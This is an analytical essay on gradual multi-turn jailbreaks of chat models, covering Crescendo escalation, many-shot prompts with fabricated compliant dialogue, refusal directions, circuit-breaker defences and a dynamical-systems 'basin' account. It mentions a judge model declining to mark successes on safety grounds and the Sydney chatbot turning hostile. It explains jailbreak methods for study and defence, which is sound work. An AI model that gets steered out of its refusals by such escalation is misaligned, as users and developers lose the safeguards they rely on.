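# Gradual Multi-Turn Jailbreaks as Movement Between Basins of Attraction

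## Refusal, gradual escalation and many-shot prompts

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks fit in one message, such as a role-play instruction or a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. Two other kinds depend on length. In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless requests and moves towards the refused one in small steps, over several turns of a seemingly ordinary conversation. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user sends a single very long prompt full of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests the model would normally refuse, followed by the real request. Both can work on models that refuse the same request when it is made on its own, which raises the question of why the preceding text matters so much.

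### How a chat model uses its transcript

A chat model is a neural network that takes a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a conversation does not change them.

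The network also carries nothing over from one reply to the next. When the user sends a second message, the software assembles the whole transcript so far and the network processes all of it. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, calls each request "independent and stateless", so a developer creates a multi-turn conversation by sending the earlier messages again. OpenAI can also store the history on its own servers, but it still bills the earlier tokens as input each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement, with server-side storage as a beta feature, and adds that the developer can write the earlier assistant messages instead of using the model's own replies.

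In symbols, let $H_{t-1}$ be the history before turn $t$ and $q_t$ the user's new message. The reply is a draw

$$r_t \sim M(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t),$$

after which the history grows by the pair $(q_t, r_t)$. The model $M$ has no subscript, because it is the same function at turn ten as at turn one. So if something "moves" during a conversation, the text moved it. The hidden activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its output) differ between turns because the transcript differs. Services often cache these numbers to save work, but the same text would produce them again. Chance enters only when the program draws tokens, and a lucky or unlucky draw affects later turns by becoming part of the transcript.

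Some chat interfaces let a user edit a message after a refusal and send it again. The conversation then continues from a transcript without the refusal, and the model stores no other record of it.

### Refusal training and the refusal direction

After its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by further training, called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make example replies more probable, including replies that decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a scoring process rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more probable. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that each of these two stages lowered the probability of a harmful reply to a request with no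 examples before it. Fine-tuning changes how probable each reply is, given the text that precedes it. Companies may put separate filters around the model, but the model's refusals come from the same computation as its other replies.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the place in that computation where refusal happens. They took 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and ran each on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the few formatting tokens that stand between the user's instruction and the reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

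$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The researchers tested the candidates on held-out instructions. They took the model's refusal direction to be the vector that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

Two interventions showed that the direction causally affects refusal. The first removed the direction by replacing every activation $x$ with $x - \hat r \hat r^{\mathsf T} x$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, which leaves no component along $\hat r$ at any layer. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then answered many of them. The second added $r$ to the activations at a single layer, and models began to refuse harmless instructions. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

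Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

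Separating harmfulness from refusal matters most for gradual attacks. The original method contrasts harmful with harmless instructions, so the resulting vector mixes the two signals. If the activations drift down that vector over a long conversation, we can't tell from this measurement whether the request has come to look less harmful or still looks as harmful but no longer leads to refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces the mixing by using only harmful requests and subtracting the average activation for those the model answered from the average for those it refused. In multi-turn attacks, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harmfulness was easier to read from the activations than refusal, and that the two directions were only weakly aligned.

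### Gradual escalation

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a general question about the subject and then builds each request on the model's previous reply. Their intuition is that language models follow patterns and give weight to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself". Working by hand, with at most four attempts at each task, they succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of seven chat systems and ten tasks. The systems were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

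Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison is suggestive but applies only in part. A person may want to stay consistent with what they remember agreeing to, whereas a chat model's earlier agreement can affect its later replies only as text in the input.

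For example, suppose a bookshop has trained its assistant never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. A customer first asks how country-house mysteries usually conceal the culprit, then which of those devices the novelist favours. In the third turn, the customer asks for a list of what the main characters were doing on the night of the crime, and in the fourth, for more detail about the last person on the list. The fourth message would look innocent in any conversation because it contains neither the novel's title nor the word "murderer".

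That is why a filter that reads one user message at a time misses the attack. The filter's decision depends only on $q_t$, but the model's reply also depends on $H_{t-1}$. By the fourth turn, nearly everything that gives the request its meaning is in the history, much of it in the model's own words. A better classifier with the same input would not help, because that input lacks the needed information. A filter on the model's replies has a better chance, since the forbidden content has to appear in one of them. In two of the Crescendo successes against Google's Gemini service, an output filter reacted to the finished text.

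### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking puts the whole attack in a single prompt. Anthropic's public account, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes a fabricated dialogue in which an assistant readily answers a long series of harmful questions. Each invented exchange is one "shot". The prompt ends with the question the attacker wants answered. Anil and colleagues, whose paper gives the technical details, found that on several tasks the attack failed completely on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256.

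"Many-shot Jailbreaking" attributes the success of many-shot prompts to in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. If the prompt contains two hundred questions, each with a compliant answer, the model is likely to give another compliant answer. Success grows with the number of examples according to a power law, as does performance on harmless tasks.

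Crescendo relies on replies the model actually gave, while a many-shot prompt relies on invented ones. The model receives both as earlier assistant text, so this difference matters less to how it processes them than it may seem. In practice, though, the difference determines who can mount the attack. The basic many-shot version needs API access, because consumer chat products don't let users insert a false history. The attacks also differ in what a filter can inspect, since a many-shot prompt arrives with all its examples at once.

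### How researchers sort these attacks

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 distinct methods of multi-turn jailbreaking. They sort them by how the attacker spreads the harmful aim over the interaction, under four labels:

- Dialogue-escalation attacks use earlier turns to change how a later request reads.
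- Strategy-refinement attacks keep a fixed target and plan or revise the route towards it.
- Trajectory-branching attacks explore several related conversations and use what one reveals to steer another.
- Session-splitting attacks divide the aim among separate sessions and reassemble the pieces outside.

A method can have more than one label. Crescendo has the first two because it escalates and adapts to each reply. The sorting involves some judgement. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion.

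Li and colleagues leave many-shot jailbreaking out of their taxonomy. They require at least two queries with real replies, or several coordinated conversations, and they exclude single prompts that contain fabricated dialogue. This is sensible because they want to know how much of an interaction a monitor must observe before the attacker's aim becomes visible. But a theory that explains Crescendo and many-shot prompts by one mechanism groups attacks that the current taxonomy separates. Branching and splitting attacks are a different problem for such a theory, because they can succeed by searching across conversations even if no single conversation moves very far.

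### What counts as a success

A typical experiment starts with a list of target requests. An attacking program, usually a language model, converses with the target model to try to get it to comply with each request within a fixed number of turns. A judge, usually a third model, scores the replies. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score $s_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ at some turn $t$ within the limit of $N$ turns.

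If an attack counts as successful when the model gives an unsafe reply at some turn, a larger turn budget can raise the measured success rate but cannot lower it, even if the chance of an unsafe reply is the same at every turn. The success rate also doesn't show whether the model keeps complying after its first unsafe reply, so any claim that a conversation has settled into compliance needs further measurements.

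Published success rates also have different denominators. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of 159 target requests for which an attack obtained a successful reply. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports the share of attempts that succeeded, with 20 attempts for each model and objective. Each attempt allowed up to ten turns and ten "backtracks" (returns to an earlier point after a refusal).

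Judges can miss successful jailbreaks and count failed ones as successes. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and found that its output sometimes recognised that the target had completed the task but did not mark a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its safety rules. They added a second judge to review the first one's reasoning, and inspected the best-scoring replies by hand. Cruder methods look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues note that this detects memorised refusals but can't establish whether a reply without one is harmful or coherent.

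Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks under the same conditions to measure how much these choices matter. The table shows the attacks' success rates against GPT-4o, as percentages of target requests.

| Attack | Original budget and judge | At most 10 interactions | Original budget, three judges must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 |
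| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 |

Foot-in-the-door has a clearly higher success rate than Crescendo under its own judge, but a much lower one when three judges have to agree. ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes with a smaller search budget. Crescendo's rate rose slightly on the smaller budget, so gaps of about five points probably mean little. Newer targets are harder to jailbreak. Against GPT-5, Crescendo's success rate was 24.1% under its own judge and 19.0% when all three had to agree.

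Requiring unanimity may exclude some real successes, so the last column may understate how often the attacks worked. Much of the disagreement concerns replies that give part of what the attacker wanted. These replies are difficult for a theory about crossing from refusal to compliance, because a lenient judge will place the crossing several turns earlier than a strict one, or find a crossing where the strict judge finds none.

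The claim examined here is that the possible transcripts of a conversation fall into two basins of attraction, regions where a conversation stays despite small disturbances. The model reliably refuses the target request in one basin and reliably complies in the other. On this account, a direct request leaves the conversation in the refusal basin, while a series of small steps or fabricated examples moves it into the compliance basin, where it stays after those steps or examples stop.

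## What a basin of attraction would be in a conversation

The idea of a basin comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when the same rule acts on something repeatedly. The usual picture is a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, but comes to rest somewhere else if it is pushed over the rim. This picture is of little use for conversations until someone specifies what corresponds to the marble, which is not obvious.

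### Definitions

A dynamical system has a state $x_t$ and an update rule $F$. If something outside the system can act on it, the rule also takes an input $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t).$$

The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Two copies of the system in the same state, given the same inputs, must therefore do the same thing (or, if chance plays a part, have the same probability of each outcome).

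With the input switched off, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction contains all the states from which the undisturbed system ends up at that attractor, and a boundary separates neighbouring basins. The restoring force is the tendency of a disturbed state to move back towards its attractor. In the notation above, it is the change $F(x, 0) - x$ when that change points towards the attractor. A system with two attractors is bistable. A strong enough push moves it from one to the other, and it stays there after the push ends.

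Not all language-model researchers use "basin of attraction" this way. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps how badly a model misbehaves as the prompt varies, and uses "attraction basin" for any connected region of the map where the misbehaviour score exceeds 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 cells with data belonged to such a region. For GPT-5-Mini, none did, but its average score was 0.47, so a slightly lower cut-off might have changed that result. The maps contain no rule that moves a prompt from one cell to another, so these regions don't attract prompts.

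*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) comes closer. When models talked to themselves in its experiments, each model's late replies settled into a bounded region of its own, with some variation by topic, role and random seed. The paper calls these regions "attractor-like basins" and presents the term as an analogy. Strictly, such a region would be the attractor, and the basin would be the set of openings that lead to it. The finding also concerns one region per model, whereas the account of jailbreaks requires two regions within the same model.

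### What could the state be?

The transcript is the safest choice of state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model system whose state is the entire sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the user supplies a token or the model draws one, which is added to the end of the sequence. This state meets the requirement above because the model's reply depends on no other record of the past. *A note on semiotic physics*, a plain-language companion to a longer post discussed below, compares the growing text to the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that keeps its memory on a tape.

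In an ordinary conversation, no transcript can be an attractor, because each message makes the transcript longer and it never returns to an earlier state. Even if the user apologises, changes the subject or asks the model to forget what came before, the earlier text is still there.

One exception arises because some software drops the oldest tokens when the text reaches the limit of what the model can read. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) models a chatbot this way, as a sliding window of fixed length, and the contents of such a window can repeat. In a 2023 post on "semiotic physics", Jan K had an early OpenAI model generate coin flips as a string of zeros and ones. Once the same digit had come up four or five times in a row, the model tended to keep repeating it. If the window is full of zeros and the model adds another zero, the window stays the same. This is close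 to an attractor in the text itself, but it isn't much like a conversation.

Outside such loops, an attractor can exist only in a summary of the transcript, meaning a function that gives conversations of any length the same kind of value. Soatto and colleagues use a trained classifier to group sentences into classes with the same meaning. Jan K maps text to points in a space of meanings, where the distance between two texts can be measured. With either method, a conversation can return to an earlier value of the summary.

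But a summary may not be a state, because it can omit details that affect later replies. Take two customers of the bookshop assistant from the earlier example, both now chatting about railway timetables, only one of whom has already obtained a list of the suspects. A summary that records only the current subject gives both conversations the same value, but the replies will differ if each customer asks for more about the last person on the list. Some conversations inside a basin defined by this summary would therefore leave it for reasons that the summary doesn't record. Anyone who proposes a basin has to show that their summary predicts the next reply nearly as well as the full transcript does.

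Hidden activations are another candidate for the state of the conversation. A researcher can record the vector at a chosen layer just before the reply begins and measure its position along the refusal direction. The vector has the same number of dimensions at every turn, so it can return to an earlier value. It is still a summary of the transcript and leaves out much of what shapes the reply. The complete set of activations leaves out less, but it grows with the text.

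It is also easy to confuse activations settling within a single pass through the network with activations settling over a conversation. Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, collects theoretical reasons to expect attractors in these models. One is a 2021 result by Ramsauer and colleagues, who showed that the attention step in a transformer (the operation by which tokens exchange information) is mathematically the same as the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a model of memory built around attractors. As Kelly acknowledges, the result applies within a single pass, which finishes before the next token exists. Activations could settle within every pass while the conversation drifted freely from turn to turn.

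The last candidate is behaviour, meaning whether the model refuses or complies. A bare label of "refused" hides how close the model came to complying, and it depends on what the user happened to ask at that turn. A better measure fixes a target request $q^*$ and asks how likely the model would be to comply with it now:

$$p_t = \Pr(\text{the reply to } q^* \text{ complies} \mid H_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the transcript after turn $t$. To estimate $p_t$, a researcher copies the transcript, adds the target request, draws many replies and throws the copies away. This leaves the original conversation untouched. Few physical systems are so convenient to study.

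This quantity fits the account best because it stays between 0 and 1 however long the conversation gets, so it can settle. The claim is then that it has one attractor near 0 and another near 1. But it depends on the choice of target request and the judge of compliance, and two conversations with the same $p_t$ may still react differently to the next message.

### The user is outside the system

A basin of attraction is defined for an undisturbed system, such as a marble left alone in a bowl. A conversation is what dynamical systems theory calls a driven system, because it stops when the user stops writing. Soatto and colleagues treat the user as an "exo-system", an external controller with its own aims and behaviour.

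A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as "no push". It could be a harmless question on an unrelated subject or a plain request to continue, and the two may well give different results. A live attacker complicates the test because they read each reply before writing the next message. If the model begins to drift back towards refusal and the attacker responds with more pressure, the record will show steady compliance that depended on that pressure. To see whether the model keeps complying by itself, the researcher needs messages written in advance. Conversations between two copies of a model involve no human but have the same problem, since each copy's messages are the other's input.

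Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, and Bhargava and colleagues apply it to prompts. They call an output reachable from a given text if some short input makes the model produce it. They searched for strings of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next token. They tested three models from 2023, the largest with 40 billion parameters.

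Across 5,000 passages, they could reach the true next token more than 97% of the time. When they chose targets from the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. The hardest test drew targets from the whole range of likelihoods, and they reached about 46% of these with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after an input of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens they could reach, original rank was a poor predictor of how long the input had to be.

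That last result suggests that a refusal with a probability of 99.9% could still be close to a boundary, because probability at one moment doesn't measure how much input it would take to change the response. Whether this carries over from single tokens to whole refusals is unknown. Bhargava and colleagues tested only the next token and left chatbots to future work.

They also prove a limit for a single attention layer. Let $Y_\perp$ be the part of the layer's existing output that doesn't point towards the desired one. An input of $k$ tokens cannot produce the desired output if

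$$\lVert Y_\perp \rVert > k\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the starting text, the layer's weights and how large a token's vector can be. The attacker thus needs at least $\lVert Y_\perp \rVert / \gamma$ tokens. This is a lower limit on the amount of input for one layer. It has nothing to do with whether the input arrives in large steps or small ones.

A state can be reachable without being stable. Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, so a skilled adversary could steer it to any meaningful state. They couldn't test one of their assumptions about how a well-trained model behaves, and they describe it as the most fragile part of the analysis. Even if they are right, the model might return to refusing as soon as the adversary stopped steering. In that case it would not have been in a basin of compliance, because a model in such a basin would stay there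 without further steering.

### A toy model with two basins

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers do not come from any chat model and have no units.

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,(x_t - x_t^3) + u_t$$

Here $x = -1$ stands for reliable refusal, $x = +1$ for reliable compliance, and $u_t$ for the push from the user's message at turn $t$. With no push, $x$ stays constant only where $x - x^3 = 0$, at $-1$, $0$ and $+1$. The middle term is negative between $-1$ and $0$, which moves the state back towards refusal, and positive between $0$ and $+1$, which moves it towards compliance, so the boundary between the two basins is at $0$.

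If the state starts at refusal ($-1$), one push of 0.5 moves it to $-0.5$, and it then returns toward refusal through $-0.69$, $-0.87$ and $-0.98$. One push of 1.1 from the same starting point moves it to $0.1$, just past the boundary. With no further pushes, the state continues through $0.15$, $0.22$ and $0.33$, and reaches $0.998$ eight turns after the push.

A push of 0.1 at every turn moves the state to $-0.9$, then $-0.886$, then $-0.881$. It stalls near $-0.88$, where the restoring force cancels the push. A push of 0.25 at every turn moves the state into the other basin at turn 10. If the user stops pushing after nine turns, the state is at about $-0.1$ and slides back to $-1$.

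The restoring force is strongest at $x = -1/\sqrt{3} \approx -0.58$, where it is about 0.19. A steady push weaker than 0.19 stalls, and a stronger one eventually crosses. For comparison, the update without the restoring force is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$.

| Push | With the restoring force | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1, once | Crosses and continues to $+1$ | Crosses and stays at $0.1$ |
| 0.25 every turn | Crosses at turn 10, after a total push of 2.5 | Reaches the boundary at turn 4, after a total of 1.0 |
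| 0.1 every turn | Stalls near $-0.88$ | Reaches the boundary at turn 10, after a total of 1.0 |

### Why small steps need a further explanation

In the toy model, the restoring force undoes part of each small step before the next one arrives. A gradual attacker therefore has to push harder in total than one who makes a single large move, and a sufficiently gradual attacker never leaves the basin. But gradual escalation is supposed to work when a direct request fails, which is the opposite of what a literal basin predicts. A literal basin might explain why a model keeps complying after an attack, but explaining why the attack had to be gradual requires an additional assumption.

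A process that reacts to large steps could provide that help. If a detector cancels any push above 0.5, the single push of 1.1 fails, the steady 0.25 succeeds, and the steady 0.1 still stalls, so only medium-sized steps work. If the detector stays but the restoring force is removed, the steady 0.25 and the steady 0.1 both succeed. The advantage of small steps over large ones therefore comes entirely from the detector, and the basin only sets a lower limit on how small the steps can be.

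The boundary might also move as the transcript grows. If we write the middle term as $0.5\,(x - b)(1 - x^2)$, the boundary is at $b$, and $b = 0$ gives the original model. Moving the boundary to $-0.5$ lowers the smallest steady push that works from 0.19 to about 0.055. The attacker who was stuck near $-0.88$ with pushes of 0.1 now crosses in seven turns. In this version, something about the conversation weakens refusal, and the small steps only keep the state from sliding back. If length alone weakens refusal, harmless padding should make later steps easier, but it should not if the weakening comes from earlier compliant replies.

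A defender of the basin account could object that the size of a step in the text doesn't show how strongly it pushes the model. A direct request is a big jump in subject matter, but it may push the model towards refusal, which would explain why it fails. The objection is fair, but it makes the account hard to test, because anyone can call a push large after seeing that it worked. A researcher needs a measure of step size that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as how harmful a judge finds each message when reading it alone.

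Real replies also involve chance. If we add random fluctuations of the right size to the toy model, they will eventually carry the state over the boundary even with a steady push of 0.1. Crossings are then rare rather than impossible, and a basin is a place where conversations stay for a long time. A user who tries again after every refusal can also get a compliant reply by chance, without moving the state at all.

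### Four tests

The toy model suggests four things to look for. Two simpler systems are useful for comparison. In one, pushes add up and nothing undoes them, as in the right-hand column above. In the other, refusal is the only attractor and the effect of every push fades, for example by half at each turn.

| Test | Two basins | Pushes add up | Pushes fade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the state return after a small push? | Yes | No | Yes |
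| Does compliance persist after pushing stops, and recover from a small push back? | Yes | It persists but doesn't recover | No |
| Is there a minimum step size? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the order of the steps matter? | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the test in the second row distinguishes a system with two basins from both simpler systems. Both halves of its question are needed, because compliance also persists in a system where pushes add up. A system whose pushes fade passes the other three tests. The first row is still needed to show bistability, because the second doesn't test whether refusal is stable too.

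To test for return, a researcher takes one step towards the target request, follows it with several neutral turns and measures $p_t$ throughout. If $p_t$ goes back to its starting value, the effect of the step has disappeared. This may be only because the neutral turns diluted the step with other text, and such fading wouldn't require a second basin.

Kelly cites a related finding by McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who interfered with models' activations to push them off their task and saw large models recover while the interference continued. Kelly says a system near an attractor would behave this way. In the toy model, however, a continuing push holds the state at $-0.88$, and the state returns to $-1$ only when the push stops. Recovery during a continuing push suggests some active correction that a simple basin doesn't have.

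Persistence alone doesn't establish a basin either, because a model's compliant replies remain in the transcript, and a model that merely accumulates evidence from the text would also keep complying. To tell the two apart, the user can push the model back toward refusal with several weak reasons, each followed by neutral turns. In a basin of compliance, the state recovers after each reason, whereas if the model is accumulating evidence, the reasons add up and it eventually goes back to refusing. One weak reason may not show the difference, because $p_t$ can stay close to 1 while the evidence for complying shrinks.

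Testing for a minimum step size requires long conversations with steps of different sizes. These can show whether ten small steps have about the same effect as five steps twice as large, as we'd expect if pushes add up. If small steps fail, they might still work over more turns than were tested.

In the toy model, changing the order of two pushes, 0.95 and 0.1, changes the outcome. With the large push first, the state goes to $-0.05$, then $0.025$, and continues to compliance. With the small push first, it goes to $-0.9$, then $-0.036$, and falls back to refusal. If pushes added up, both orders would end at $0.05$. If they faded, the conversation would get further with the large push last, because the most recent push would have had the least time to fade.

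In a real conversation, though, order nearly always matters simply because later messages depend on earlier ones. The bookshop customer can't ask about the last person on a list before there is a list. The test isn't very informative unless the steps make sense in any order, and even then, finding that order matters rules out only the possibility that the steps' effects simply add up.

Kelly proposes a different test, the ratio

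$$A = \frac{R_{\text{out}}}{R_{\text{in}}}$$

between the smallest intervention on the activations that moves a model out of a mode of behaviour and the smallest that moves it in. Kelly expects a ratio of about 1 if the model is only responding to its text, and a larger one if the mode is an attractor. The toy model is a counterexample. Entering compliance means leaving refusal, and either journey takes one push of just over 1, so the ratio is 1 even though there are two basins. The ratio would detect that one basin is harder to leave than the other, which is worth knowing but isn't the same thing. Kelly also expects the exit from an attractor to be abrupt and the entry smooth. With two neighbouring basins, an exit from one is an entry into the other, so both should be abrupt.

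Kelly gives most weight to path dependence "under matched-context conditions", where a model shows the same behaviour after two different histories but is harder to shift after one of them. This evidence is less decisive for a model that keeps no memory outside the transcript. If the two transcripts are identical, nothing about the model's next reply can differ. If only the behaviour is the same, the difference in text may fully explain why the model is harder to shift after one history. Kelly's paper is conceptual and reports no original measurements.

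### The origin of the idea

The idea of refusal as an attractor goes back at least to early 2023 and a set of informal essays about "simulators". Janus uses this term for language models seen as machines that can imitate any process that produces text, including any character in a story. One of the essays, a post by Jan K, defined terms from dynamical systems, such as "attractor", for text. It calls a text an attractor sequence if small changes to it lead to much the same continuation. One of the examples is the stock reply ChatGPT gave to jailbreak attempts.

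That definition describes a model that isn't sensitive to small changes in wording, not a conversation that goes back to refusing after a disturbance. The post also treats the individual token as the state, and a reader objected that it should be the whole sequence. The reader was right by the definition above, since the latest token alone doesn't determine what comes next. Jan K presents the post as exploratory and concedes in a footnote that, without a solid theory, "introducing vocabulary just begs the question".

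The best-known argument came two months later, in March 2023, when Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. In Nintendo's games, Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi. Nardo makes two claims that are easy to run together, and *Thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a later discussion, separates them. The Waluigi effect itself is that training a model to have some good property makes it easier to bring out the opposite. The other claim, which the later post names the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture", is that the bad characters are attractors. Nardo's argument for it goes roughly like this:

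1. A model told to play a well-behaved assistant produces a mixture of characters. Some are sincere, and others are impostors who only pretend to be well behaved.
2. An impostor might at any moment do something that a sincere character never would.
3. The mixture includes impostors, so there is always some chance that this happens.
4. When it happens, it rules out the sincere characters for good.
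5. Nothing rules out the impostors in the same way, because an impostor can do anything that a sincere character does.
6. So the longer the conversation lasts, the surer it is to end with an impostor.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, as readers of the post pointed out. Good behaviour is evidence against an impostor, though it can't rule one out. Suppose the sincere character is always polite, the impostor is polite half the time, and the model begins with even odds between them. After $n$ polite replies, the impostor's share of the mixture is $1/(2^n + 1)$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. Even if the conversation never ends, the chance that a rude reply ever comes is one half.

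The argument is stronger if the model forgets earlier replies. Suppose it can take only the last ten into account. Then the impostor's share never falls below 1/1025, so the chance of a rude reply never falls below 1/2050, and a rude reply must come eventually. After ten polite replies in a row, the average wait for a rude one is 2,050 replies.

But forgetting also works in the other direction. The impostor is still polite half the time, so it will eventually give ten polite replies in a row, and the rude ones will drop out of the context. This takes 2,046 replies on average. The model then spends about as long in one condition as in the other, so the asymmetry disappears. To restore the asymmetry, Nardo needs an impostor who stays rude permanently once exposed.

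The claim that one bad reply rules out the sincere characters is also doubtful. Stories contain good people who pretend to be bad, and a later line can reveal the pretence. More importantly, developers can train a model on conversations in which an assistant slips and then corrects itself, which would make a correction more likely after a slip. Nardo expected reinforcement learning from human feedback not to help, because an impostor who behaves well under evaluation earns the same reward as a sincere character. That is a reason to think impostors will survive training, but not that a model can't recover after one bad reply.

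As evidence, Nardo cited several widely shared conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, turned hostile and never became friendly again. These examples came from a list of cases in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a conversation that recovered after one bad reply was less likely to make such a list.

Nardo's picture also differs from the account of jailbreaks examined here in how many attractors it has. Its state is the balance between characters, which summarises the transcript, and its only attractor is on the side of misbehaviour. Good behaviour is therefore temporary, and a long enough chat should go wrong without anyone pushing it. In the account examined here, refusal is stable too, and it takes a series of pushes to move the conversation out of it. If a model kept refusing through hundreds of neutral turns, that would be evidence against Nardo's picture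 but consistent with the two-basin account.

Other informal posts have since stated the hypothesis by describing refusal training as digging a "gravity well" in a model's activations. One reports an experiment on a single small model, in which the author held the activations away from refusal while the model wrote its reply. The experiment doesn't measure what happens between turns, when only the transcript changes.

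## Does a gradual attack leave the refusal region or never enter it?

The first message of a gradual attack is harmless and the model answers it, so the conversation doesn't seem to start inside the refusal basin. It therefore isn't obvious what the attack moves "out of" that basin.

Describing a gradual attack as movement between basins could mean that the model's state starts in the refusal region and the attack pushes it out, or that the state starts among harmless requests and never enters the refusal region. Which description fits depends partly on what we measure. If we measure $p_t$, the probability that the model would comply with the target request if someone made it now, every attack on a well-trained model starts in the refusal region, because $p_t$ is close to 0 before the first message. But the hidden activations recorded while the model processes the user's actual messages start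 among those for harmless requests, because the early messages are harmless.

The two measures can also disagree at the end of a successful attack. Suppose the bookshop assistant has just given the customer more detail about the last person on the list. If the customer had asked for the murderer's name at that point, the assistant might have given it, which would mean the conversation had weakened the refusal. Or it might have declined, as it would have at the start, in which case $p_t$ never rose and the customer succeeded only by finding a message that didn't set off a refusal. A researcher could tell these cases apart by replacing the last message of many successful attacks with the plain target request.

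We can't answer this question from transcripts of successful attacks alone. A program running Crescendo backtracks after a refusal, so the final transcript contains no refusals, even if the model refused several times.

### Circuit breakers

The most direct evidence comes from a model hardened with circuit breakers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed this defence as an alternative to refusal training. Circuit breakers alter the activations that arise while the model is writing harmful text, so that it can't continue, whatever the prompt.

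The training uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies, often with the requests removed so that the model's ordinary refusal doesn't interfere. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tune another copy. If $a$ is the original model's activation on a piece of text and $a'$ is the new model's, training minimises

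$$c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(a_s, a'_s)\bigr) + c_r \lVert a_r - a'_r \rVert_2,$$

where $s$ marks text from the circuit breaker set and $r$ marks text from the retain set. The first term pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The second keeps activations on other text where they were. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ change during training, so that the emphasis moves from the first term to the second. A hardened model that starts on a harmful reply tends to break off into a refusal or into nonsense.

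Circuit breakers reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, across nine kinds of attack and one condition with no attack. Zou and colleagues say they focused on single-turn conversations.

### One reply after different histories

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran automated Crescendo attacks on both versions of this model. The attacks succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers removed nine-tenths of the single-turn successes but only about a sixth of the Crescendo successes.

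The comparison is rough, because the two papers use different target requests and different judges, and a Crescendo attempt gets several chances to succeed. The effect of circuit breakers also varied a lot between the ten objectives. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another. With 20 scored attempts per objective, every rate would be a multiple of 5%, so the published figures seem to leave some attempts out. Even so, the hardened model did much worse against Crescendo than its single-turn results suggest.

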